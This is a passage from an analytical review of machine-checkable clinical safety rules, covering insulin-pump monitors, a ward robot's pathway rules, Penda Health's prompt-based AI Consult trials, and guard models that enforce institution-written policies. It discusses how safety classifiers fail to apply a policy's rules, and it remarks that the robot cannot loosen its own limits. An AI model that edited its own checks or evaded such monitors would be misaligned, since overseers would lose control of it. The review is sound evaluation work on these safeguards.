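The *F1 score* combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The personal thresholds caught more hazards without adding many false alarms, which stayed below 1% with either set. The comparison covers only three patients, but it isolates the effect of adapting the thresholds because the rules themselves stayed the same.

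The paper's headline result, an "up to 1.4 times increase" in F1 score over other monitors, needs more caution. The new monitor scored 0.98, about 2.4 times the 0.41 scored by a monitor based on general medical guidelines, which require glucose to stay between 70 and 180 and limit how fast it may change. On the UVA-Padova patients, the guideline monitor gave a false alarm at 99% of the steps where no hazard followed. A monitor that predicted the next glucose value from a model of the body scored 0.96 on the same patients, nearly as high as the new monitor, but only 0.73 on Glucosym.

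*Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later journal paper by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, reports scores on the UVA-Padova patients of 0.75 for the guideline monitor and 0.97 for the new monitor. Most of the record lead was gone. The gain from personal thresholds also shrank, with a score of 0.96 against 0.89 for shared ones.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted by time step or by night. In the 2021 study, the new monitor gave false alarms at no more than 1% of five-minute steps, but its false alarm rates by run were 12% and 10% on the two simulators. A patient who has to sleep next to the device would probably care more about the rate per night.

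Zhou and colleagues then had the monitor stop the pump when it predicted too much insulin and give a fixed maximum dose when it predicted too little. This prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. With the same responses, a monitor based on decision trees prevented 40% but caused 227 new hazards, and the one that predicted the next glucose value prevented only 4%, probably because its warnings came too late. The new monitor's warnings typically came about two hours ahead.

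Nearly half the hazards still happened. A pump can stop adding insulin, but it can't remove what is already in the body, and the researchers name the lack of any other treatment as a limitation of the result. They also made the crude choice of a fixed maximum dose so that all the monitors would respond in the same way. A correct warning doesn't protect the patient if the wrong dose follows, and after a false alarm the maximum dose could itself be dangerous.

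### From simulated patients to real ones

The monitor assumes the glucose readings are right. If the sensor reports 190 and rising when the true value is 80, the controller and the monitor both receive the wrong number. The monitor might then block a command to reduce insulin, even though the patient needs less insulin. Zhou and colleagues point to other methods for detecting faulty sensors, but a hospital or manufacturer would have to add one before relying on the rules.

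Learning the thresholds for a real person is harder still. Researchers can't deliberately break a patient's pump to learn when she is in danger, so her records will mostly show the pump working. In the later paper, a monitor with thresholds learned only from fault-free runs missed 27% of hazards, compared with 2% when the training runs included faults. The faults therefore have to come from a simulation of that patient. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that moving a personal model from simulation to reality might be difficult, and suggest estimating the patient's characteristics from physical examinations or data on how her body responds.

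They also tested the method on records from 168 people, aged 14 to 71, who had used a commercial artificial pancreas for six months in a clinical trial. The monitor learned from 80% of each person's data and reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the rest. It also predicted 99.5% of the recorded episodes of very high or very low glucose. This is better evidence than simulation alone because the data came from people eating meals and going about their lives. But the monitor only read the records and never changed a dose, so the test can't show whether acting on its warnings would have helped.

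*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to respond to a predicted hazard. The system predicts the patient's glucose, plans a gradual return to the target range, and calculates the doses needed to follow that plan. It prevented hazards in 92.8% of 6,545 simulated runs that would otherwise have become hazardous. Rules alone succeeded in 50.9%, since a rule can call for more insulin without giving the amount, and a version that learned from data without the rules succeeded in 52.7%. The combined system caused no new hazards in 11,095 runs that were already safe. When the researchers also simulated attacks on the sensor and reconstructed the missing readings from earlier ones, the success rate fell to 88.7%.

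These runs again left out meals and exercise, and the researchers tested the response only in simulation because a live test would put patients at risk. The models are also specific to a patient and a device, so they need recalibrating or retraining when the patient, the device or the patient's surroundings change. A limit that fits one person closely may therefore need more upkeep than a general one, and someone has to notice when it no longer fits.

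Newer tools account for more of daily life. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that checked an insulin pump model over 1,000 simulated days, each with three meals, and allowed for errors in estimating carbohydrates. The fix was to reduce the controller's response to glucose from 0.05 to 0.038 units of insulin per mg/dL. This improves the general setting before anyone uses the pump, but it doesn't produce a limit for an individual patient.

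### A care pathway as a set of rules

Hospitals already write down much of the information a monitor would need in *clinical pathways*, which are plans of care over time that list the drugs to give, the measurements to take, the targets to reach and the order of the steps. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi et al., 2026) proposes translating these pathways into STL so that a robot on the ward can check whether patients are receiving the prescribed care.

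The robot would go to a patient when a measurement is due, check with its camera that the patient is there, and start the blood pressure cuff. A monitor on board would compare the results with four types of constraint from the pathway:

- *Range constraints* set limits on a measurement, such as a target band for blood pressure.
- *Temporal constraints* set when and how often staff or devices take measurements.
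- *Sequence constraints* set the order of clinical actions.
- *Cross-modal constraints* link events on different devices. For example, blood pressure should fall within a certain time after the pill dispenser opens.

In their example, a patient with high blood pressure takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00, and the pressure should respond within one to three hours. The pathway requires five measurements a day, with a systolic pressure between 110 and 140 mmHg. At 08:55 the reading is 152. The range has a lower and an upper limit, so the robustness score is the smaller of the two margins:

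min(152 − 110, 140 − 152) = min(42, −12) = −12

The patient is 12 mmHg above the band, but the rule on the drug's effect is still undecided because the pill has until 10:00 to work. A nurse who received only the alert might call a doctor, while one who also knew the pill had more time might measure again in an hour.

Unlike a general limit, a pathway lets the same formula score a reading differently for different patients. The woman with arterial spasm, whose doctors want her systolic pressure between 160 and 180, scores 10 at 170. Under the pathway for high blood pressure, she would score −30 and set off an alarm. The robot can apply the right range without any information about the spasm, as long as her doctors have assigned her the right pathway.

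Franchini and colleagues keep the severity of a violation separate from the monitor's confidence that it is real. Severity is the robustness score. Confidence comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put a range around each prediction. A loose blood pressure cuff might give an extreme but unreliable reading, while a well-fitted one might give a reliable reading just over the limit. A single anomaly score would combine severity and confidence, and staff would have to guess whether to treat the patient or check the equipment.

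The paper's example day contains three alerts:

| Time | Event | Severity | Confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | Blood pressure of 152 | −12 | 0.94 | The patient's pressure is too high |
| 15:00 | Measurement cut off after 9 seconds | −21 | 0.71 | The cuff has failed |
| 21:02 | Unscheduled opening of the pill dispenser | −8 | 0.42 | Possible tampering |

Franchini and colleagues made up the day in the trace to explain the design, so the numbers don't measure how often the monitor would be right. Nobody has deployed the system or tested it with patients.

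The monitor in this illustrative table is supposed to rank alerts by severity, but −12 is in mmHg, and a failed cuff or an extra dose has no natural measure in mmHg. Unless someone decides how many seconds of missing readings are as bad as 12 mmHg, the cuff alert will rank above the blood pressure alert for no clinical reason. The insulin rules have the same problem because glucose and insulin on board are measured in different units.

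The 21:02 alert is also less certain than it looks. The paper attributes it partly to a pill event with no fall in blood pressure afterwards, but two minutes after the scheduled dose is too early to expect a fall. Only the dose count could trigger the alert that soon. A later fall wouldn't show whether the patient took a second pill, because the scheduled one could explain it. The robot responds by alerting the clinician and locking the dispenser, which seems sensible if the patient is about to take a double dose, but less so if he dropped the first pill on the floor.

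Conformal prediction's ranges may be least reliable around clinical events, when staff need them most. The method guarantees these ranges only if new data resemble the old in a particular statistical sense, and Franchini and colleagues acknowledge that vital signs routinely stop doing so around such events.

The robot can't write or change its own rules. The clinician writes the pathway, a separate computer translates it into STL, and the robot receives the result at the start of a session. The robot therefore can't loosen a limit by editing a rule that interferes with its task. However, this arrangement could delay updates. If a doctor changes the target at noon, during a session, the robot will keep checking the old target until the next session. The hospital would need a way to send urgent changes to the robot without letting the robot make them itself.

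### Who translates the protocol

Both designs depend on someone turning medical knowledge into exact rules. For the insulin monitor, an analyst chooses the hazards and measurements with help from clinicians. Franchini and colleagues expect either a library of templates or a tool that lets clinicians write the rules themselves, and they list this as an open problem.

Arden Syntax is an older language for medical rules. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (2006) explains that each of its modules holds the logic for a single decision. The standards body Health Level Seven adopted the language, and several commercial record systems supported it, according to *A national clinical decision support infrastructure* (2009). This adoption and support should have made it possible for hospitals to share their rules.

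Suppose one hospital writes a module that warns doctors about a drug when the patient's potassium is above 5.5. The module has to find the potassium result, which each hospital stores under its own name and in its own database. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* (2015) lists the parts of a module, which include separate slots for data, logic and action. In the data slot, the module's writer puts the local database query inside curly braces. A second hospital can copy the logic but has to rewrite the query, and if the new query points to the wrong test, the rule will run on the wrong number. This became known as the *curly braces problem*.

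*A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (2012) describes a health system with 2,300 medication rules that worked only in its outpatient records. Other parts of the organisation could probably have used the rules, but staff would have had to copy them by hand. Most of the health system's rules used local dictionaries of terms.

One remedy is to keep the data definitions out of the rules. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* (2014) did this with a newer language whose rules refer to shared models of clinical data. This makes the logic easier to reuse, but each hospital still has to connect its own records to the shared models. *Phenotype execution and modeling architecture to support disease surveillance* (2024) found the same problem outside hospitals' alert systems, where the code researchers share to define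 diseases is often still tied to the structure of their own data.

The insulin rules have their own curly braces problem. No sensor measures insulin on board, so a rule such as "insulin on board > 2 units" depends on how the value is calculated. The monitor in Zhou and colleagues' later paper calculates it from past doses, using a curve that peaks after, for example, 75 minutes. A pump that uses a different curve will get a different number from the same doses, so a threshold learned with one calculation may be too high or too low for the other. In the ward robot's rules, "the patient took a pill" means only that the dispenser opened. If a patient opens it but doesn't take the pill, the monitor will count the rule as followed, at least until the patient's blood pressure fails to fall.

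Translation therefore needs someone who knows the medicine and someone who knows what each device records. It has to be repeated when a new guideline changes the logic, a new pump changes the meaning of a measurement, or a change in the patient makes the threshold wrong. Different people will notice these changes, so a hospital can't leave all the updates to the person who wrote the rule. When many people write rules, their definitions can also clash. *Requirements for guidelines systems* (2012) argues that guideline languages gave too little attention to this kind of complexity, and recommends ordinary software methods that let teams work on separate parts without such conflicts.

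### What the rules leave out

Standard STL can't express some medical requirements, such as a limit on total time with low blood pressure, because it has no operator for adding up time across episodes. The one-hour limit applies to each episode separately, so a patient could spend 50 minutes below 55, recover for 10, and repeat this all day without breaking the rule. That patient would have low pressure for 20 hours out of 24.

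Chen and colleagues introduced an operator that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a period, whether or not the time is continuous. They used it for daily glucose limits: less than 4% of the day (about 58 minutes) below 70 mg/dL, less than 25% above 180, and at least 70% in between. With a reading every five minutes, the 70% requirement means that at least 202 of the day's 288 readings must be in range. The requirement's robustness score is the 202nd largest margin, so a positive score means at least 202 readings are in range. They tested the operator on simulated glucose data.

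Rules that involve counting can also be hard to express. The ward robot's monitor uses separate counters to check that a patient has had five measurements and two doses, because the standard language doesn't handle this well. The language used in the stroke study was designed for guidelines, but it can't express a count of the intensive care patients who reach a certain severity score within 24 hours of arrival, an example given in *A configurable method for clinical quality measurement through electronic health records* (2022).

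Engineers can extend a formal rule language to cover durations and counts, but they can't write a rule about something nobody has recorded, such as whether a patient looks waterlogged. Protocols also contain phrases such as "unless clinically inappropriate", which a clinician can interpret but STL can represent only as a yes-or-no input that somebody has to set. A language model can take the protocol in ordinary language, which avoids the translation, but then nobody can calculate from the text alone whether the system will apply it correctly, as they could for the reading of 152.

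## A clinic network that wrote local guidelines into a model's instructions

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read a clinician's notes during each visit and warn about possible mistakes. Penda put its local protocol in the *prompt*, the text the model receives before it answers. Staff can change these rules by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

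Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship and treats complaints ranging from coughs to chest pain. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how Penda built the tool and what happened when half its clinicians used it. Several of these researchers work for OpenAI, which made the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

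### Two earlier systems

Penda's first decision support system, from 2019–2020, used decision trees to show reminders for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. Penda was improving quality in other ways at the same time, so the reminders may not explain the whole rise. Clinical officers still made errors in taking histories, diagnosing and treating, and the trees couldn't cover the variety of patients the officers saw.

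In February 2024 Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback when a clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases, 99 of them usable, and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about one in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

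The panel also found that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, so following them did not guarantee safe advice. Some errors came from local facts that guidelines may not include. The model read "FGC", the clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although normal readings are lower in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

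Clinicians didn't reliably filter out the bad advice. They at least partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, though follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. They also ignored a lot of good advice, and made no changes in 62% of visits.

### What the prompt contains

The second version, from January 2025, runs without a button. When a clinician finishes typing in one of the record's main fields and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can keep their original decision. The definition of red, like the sepsis alert threshold, limits what can go ahead without a warning.

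Penda wrote separate instructions for vital signs, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Each set defines the three colours and gives example visits with the correct response. Each review starts a new conversation, so the model doesn't receive its own earlier advice. This may be why one clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach to managing a patient.

Much of the local context is practical. The treatment instructions list nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as first choices for urinary infections in Kenya, and rule out co-trimoxazole as a first choice because it is used in managing tuberculosis. They also explain that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin as its name might suggest, which a developer in another country would be unlikely to think of including. The instructions for tests tell the model not to treat a test as missing if only a larger hospital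 would do it.

However, the summary of guidelines is short. The treatment instructions cover dehydration in young children and urinary infections in detail. For most other conditions, they tell the model to follow Kenyan and World Health Organization guidelines without quoting them, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. When Penda surveyed its clinicians, one asked for Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergencies.

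The instructions also contradict themselves. The criteria for yellow include patients who have a breathing complaint and no recorded respiratory rate, but a later paragraph and a worked example require red for these patients. If the rules were written in a formal language, an engineer could search for such conflicts automatically. The language model returns one colour, and the clinician can't tell that the rules conflict.

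### Tuning the alerts with clinicians

Penda made hundreds of design decisions before and during the rollout. Several changed when clinicians received a warning or how severe it was.

Penda first ran the review only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Moving the review to when the clinician leaves a field probably improved safety and usability, because a warning is easier to act on before the patient has heard the decision.

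The new trigger could cause repeated alerts. If a red alert about an earlier stage appeared while a clinician was halfway through a note, acknowledging it set off a review of the unfinished note, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering reviews. This made the tool less annoying with no obvious loss of safety, since the note still got a review when the clinician finished it.

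Penda added examples to make the model return red when vital signs were missing, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. This change put safety first and accepted some extra work. But the published instructions are milder, calling for red when all vital signs are missing and usually for yellow when only some are. Penda didn't need a language model for this check, because temperature and pulse have their own fields in the record and an ordinary program could detect an empty one every time.

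*Incomplete histories.* In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts for missing parts of the patient's history. Korom and colleagues accept that these requests for more history were "not unreasonable", but meeting them all would have changed Penda's way of working too much. Penda therefore relaxed the rule so that, for example, a missing sexual history no longer justifies a red alert if the patient has a mild sore throat.

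This change traded some completeness for usability. It could still have made patients safer overall if clinicians would otherwise have started to ignore red alerts, but Penda didn't compare patient safety under the two settings. Physicians later rated a sample of visits and found a significant error in the history in 14.5% of those where the tool's last verdict on the history was green. The relaxed rule may be why the tool missed some of these errors.

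During the first month of use, clinicians' feedback helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests its clinics didn't have. A patient may still need one of those tests, so the instructions call for a yellow alert that recommends referral. The patient's safety then depends on whether a busy clinician opens the bell to read the alert.

The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. It also preferred a fast model to one that reasons for longer. This sacrifices some quality, but even better advice is of little use after the patient has left.

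### Coaching clinicians to respond

Even after these changes, clinicians often left problems unresolved. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the tool's last rating of at least one part of the visit was red. At the start, this was 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for a comparison group who didn't. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

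The measure helps find clinicians who never read the alerts, but it counts a justified refusal as a failure. One clinician complained of getting red for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. A clinician in that position could improve their ranking by prescribing tablets that the patient can't keep down.

### The 2025 study

Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In the end, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 didn't. It also ran silently for those 49, so the researchers could see what alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

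A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results from 1 March, when the coaching began. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

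| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 50% |

These are worthwhile improvements for a tool that costs little to run, but physicians still found a treatment error in about half the visits where clinicians had access to it. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

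They could judge only what clinicians had written down. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in record-keeping, particularly for histories, where a question the clinician asked but didn't record looks like one they never asked.

Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they felt they had been treated.

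Clinicians seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits with a red alert at the first review of any stage fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among those who didn't. Looser alert rules can't explain the difference, because the same tool reviewed both groups. Clinicians may partly have learned how to write notes that avoid alerts, but first-time red alerts about treatment fell too, which suggests that some of their decisions also changed.

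Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In one case an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the tool issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

The study used GPT-4o, which newer models have superseded. OpenAI reports that performance on its own health benchmark doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3, so a newer model might give better advice from the same instructions.

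### A later trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed almost immediately, from April to July 2025. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

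The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Pipeline, contributed 585 patients to the comparison group and 90 to the AI Consult group.

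The trial therefore didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failure. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Some benefits could also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, and that she said the child would otherwise have gone home.

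The notes did improve again. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes higher when clinicians had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72%. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, and the low uptake may have limited its effect on patients.

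### How much the local rules contributed

Both studies compare the whole tool with no tool, so they can't show how many errors the Kenyan guidance prevented. Clinicians who had AI Consult also received a capable general model and a second check on every visit, and those in the 2025 study received coaching. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% after the coaching began, but Penda was still fixing the alerts and the tool's speed during that first month, so the effect of coaching is uncertain too.

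The local guidelines could make a large or a small difference. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models followed international guidance considerably more often when given the relevant text. But *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that leading models outscored local clinicians on written cases in Kenya, and cites a similar result from Rwanda. A model with extensive knowledge of African primary care may gain less from a page of local rules, though these cases don't test its knowledge of which tests a particular clinic can do.

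The trial roughly tests one of the rules. The instructions published with the 2025 study say the tool should return red if a child's arm measurement indicates malnutrition but malnutrition isn't listed as a diagnosis. Among the children under five in the trial's analysis of malnutrition, 38% received the diagnosis when the clinician had the tool and 36% when the clinician didn't. This result provides no evidence that writing the rule into the prompt changed what clinicians did. However, with only 250 children, the trial could have missed a real difference, and clinicians may have seen the alert and ignored it.

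The old decision trees seem to have done better on the conditions they covered, though the comparison is rough. With the trees, adherence to specific guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% in a before-and-after comparison, while the AI Consult studies counted errors of every kind. Penda could use both methods, with fixed rules covering dehydration doses and missing vital signs, where the correct response is known in advance, and the language model reviewing the rest of the visit.

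Penda could also measure what its local text adds. It could run the tool silently and send each visit to the model twice, once with the Kenyan guidance and once without. Kenyan physicians could then judge the cases where the responses differ. This would cost little, since the model cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, and no patient would have to miss a warning they would otherwise have received.

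## Language models trained to follow a safety policy supplied by the institution

Penda wrote its rules into the prompt of a general-purpose model and relied on the model to apply them. Some developers instead train a model specifically to read and follow a safety policy, so that an institution can change the policy without retraining the model.

For most language models, the developer decides what the model must refuse and trains it on many examples, so every customer gets the same safety standard. In the earlier notation, the developer picks one context *c*₀ during training, whereas a model that reads a policy receives *c* as text each time someone uses it.

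### One dosing question, two policies

Suppose someone asks a language model how much paracetamol a 42 kg woman can have in 24 hours. Two institutions run the model under different policies, both invented for this example. A public health service uses it as a telephone helpline. Its policy lets the model quote the limits on the packet but not calculate a dose for an individual, and requires it to refer anyone under 50 kg to a pharmacist. A hospital pharmacy runs the same model for its staff, and its policy allows adults under 50 kg up to four doses a day of 15 mg per kg.

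The helpline should mention the packet's adult limit of 4,000 mg, warn that this may be too much for someone so light, and refer the caller to a pharmacist. The pharmacy's version should give the dose as 630 mg (42 × 15), or 2,520 mg a day. Neither answer suits the other setting, because the helpline can't check the woman's weight or whether she has liver disease, and a nurse who gets only a referral has to find the dose elsewhere.

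The two questions can have identical wording, so the model needs information from outside the question to tell them apart. The institution should supply that information, because a caller could falsely claim to be a nurse.

### Training on one request with several policies

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to train a model to follow a safety policy supplied in its prompt. An institution writes a *safety config*, a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce, and the config is placed before the user's request. In one example, a video game company allows fights, blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. In another, a publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions forbids alcohol. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model wrote about one that serves juice, coffee and tea.

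The researchers started with about 40,000 requests, many of them risky, and sorted the risks into eight categories such as violence and privacy violation. They paired each request with four configs. One might forbid every risk, another might allow some of the risks in the request, and another all of them. Because the right response depends on the config, the model can't learn that a request is always acceptable or always forbidden.

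Two versions of GPT-4o, one of them with its safety training removed, wrote several responses to each pairing. Another model identified the risks in each response and judged whether it addressed the request. Each response then got an error score:

error = *α* × (allowed risks) + *β* × (forbidden risks) + *γ* (if it doesn't address the request)

where *α* is smaller than *γ*, and *γ* is smaller than *β*. With illustrative values of 1, 5 and 20, a fight scene scores 1 under the game company's config and a refusal scores 5, so the fight scene is better. Under a config that forbids violence, the same scene scores 20 and the refusal is better. The researchers turned these comparisons into 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses. They first trained the model to imitate the better ones, then to prefer them to the worse ones.

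### What the tests found

To test models on new policies, Zhang and colleagues kept three risk categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of training. The table shows results on configs based on those categories for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters.

| Version of the model | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but forbidden | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config and five worked examples in the prompt | 20.2% | 3.0% | 0.141 |
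| Trained to follow configs | 42.8% | 8.0% | 0.293 |
| Trained, and also filtering its own responses | 36.6% | 4.0% | 0.274 |

The overall score is the average helpfulness of the responses, each rated from 0 to 1 and counted as negative if the config forbids the response. A refusal scores 0. Training doubled the score, but the model also produced forbidden content more than twice as often, partly because it refused less. Zhang and colleagues call this rate low, which is reasonable for fiction.

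A hospital might weigh the results differently. Suppose a forbidden response does *w* times as much harm as a helpful one does good, ignoring degrees of helpfulness. The filtered version is better than the unfiltered one when *w* is above about 1.6, and the version without special training is the best of the three when *w* is above about 16. A dangerous dose could easily be more than 16 times as bad as a useful answer is good, so a hospital shouldn't choose a model by the overall score.

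People also judged responses to 200 requests under five realistic configs written by safety testers. The trained model gave a helpful, allowed response to 77% of the requests and a helpful but forbidden one to 8%. It had particular trouble with requests that it should only partly fulfil. The paracetamol question on the helpline is one such request, because the model is allowed to quote the packet but not to work out the dose.

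### Guard models that read a policy

An institution can also give its policy to a *guard*, a separate model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), an ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without receiving the policy that people used to label them, so changing the policy requires retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard model instead receives the policy together with the content, and returns a verdict and its reasoning.

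In the announcement, OpenAI claims that developers can apply any policy, including one they write themselves, and that reasoning helps the model with newly written policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and a verdict counted as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger version met this standard only 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking.

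This is a strict test. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46% would mean the model was right about 86% of the time on each policy. But OpenAI didn't report separate results for policies that were new to the model, so the test doesn't support the claim about newly written policies.

OpenAI acknowledges that its guard can be slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. Few hospitals have that many labelled breaches of their own pharmacy policy, so a guard that reads the policy may be their only practical choice. They should be careful with its explanations, though, because these can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy.

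Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, tested their model on new rules. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies for training. Their test set has 543 dialogues and shares no individual rule with the training set. Half of its policies have at least ten rules. The eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard model did better than GPT-4o-mini on this test. Llama Guard 3, an older guard model meant to accept custom categories, had an F1 score of only 0.13. One intended use is a medical service that blocks sexual content but allows discussion of anatomy.

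### Does the guard use the rule?

A guard could do well on new rules by recognising conduct that most policies forbid, while making little use of the policy it was given. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by taking conversations that break a rule and removing only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict changes to "safe". DynaGuard changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first.

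DynaGuard makes some use of the policy, since it flagged almost nothing without one, but it seems to have trouble connecting its verdict to a particular rule. If the pharmacy dropped its 15 mg rule, a guard like this might keep flagging doses above the old limit. *LPG* also presents a competing guard, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful, and the method is simple enough for a hospital to try on its own policy.

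*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar idea for images. It shows a guard the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. A guard that always answers "safe" is therefore right half the time but earns no credit. A pharmacist could write similar pairs from the paracetamol question to detect a model that gives everyone the same answer.

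Training on one kind of policy may not help much with another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding safety policies to a small guard model's training raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same collection, but barely improved its scores on two other tests, one of them from the DynaGuard project. All these results concern conversations and images, and none measures whether patients were safer. Bergamaschi and colleagues' test with regional medical guidelines is closer to hospital work, and models often departed from the guidelines in that test too.

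### Exceptions, conflicts and old documents

Hospital policies contain many exceptions. For example, the pharmacy might limit patients with liver disease to three doses a day unless a liver specialist approves four. A 42 kg woman with liver disease could then have 1,890 mg a day, or 2,520 mg with the specialist's approval. The model has to find three rules and apply them in the right order, and it has to notice if the question doesn't say whether she has liver disease.

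*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name every rule that a conversation broke and no others, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, did so in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditions. When the researchers rewrote the policies using invented concepts, so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew, the rate fell to 12.9%.

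A model gets no credit if it misses one of three broken rules, so these figures don't mean that it misses most violations. The invented concepts are also harder than anything a hospital is likely to write. The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is more worrying, because it comes from the exceptions that make a local policy useful. Newer models may do better. Zhang, He and colleagues also found that models did better when the policy was more clearly structured, and a pharmacist can improve a policy's structure now.

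Structure won't settle a conflict between two documents. Suppose the surgical ward's own pain protocol gives every adult 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day. The woman who weighs 42 kg could then receive 4,000 mg a day, but the pharmacy's policy allows her only 2,520 mg. If neither document takes priority, a model that picks one is guessing, even if it picks the lower dose. It should report the conflict, and someone at the hospital should decide which document applies.

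A hospital may have too many policies to put in every prompt, so a product that uses them needs a search step to choose the relevant ones. The search can return the adult policy for a child, or last year's edition. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that the wrong guideline can be worse than none. Training a model to follow supplied text more faithfully could add to the problem, since the model would also follow outdated policies more faithfully.

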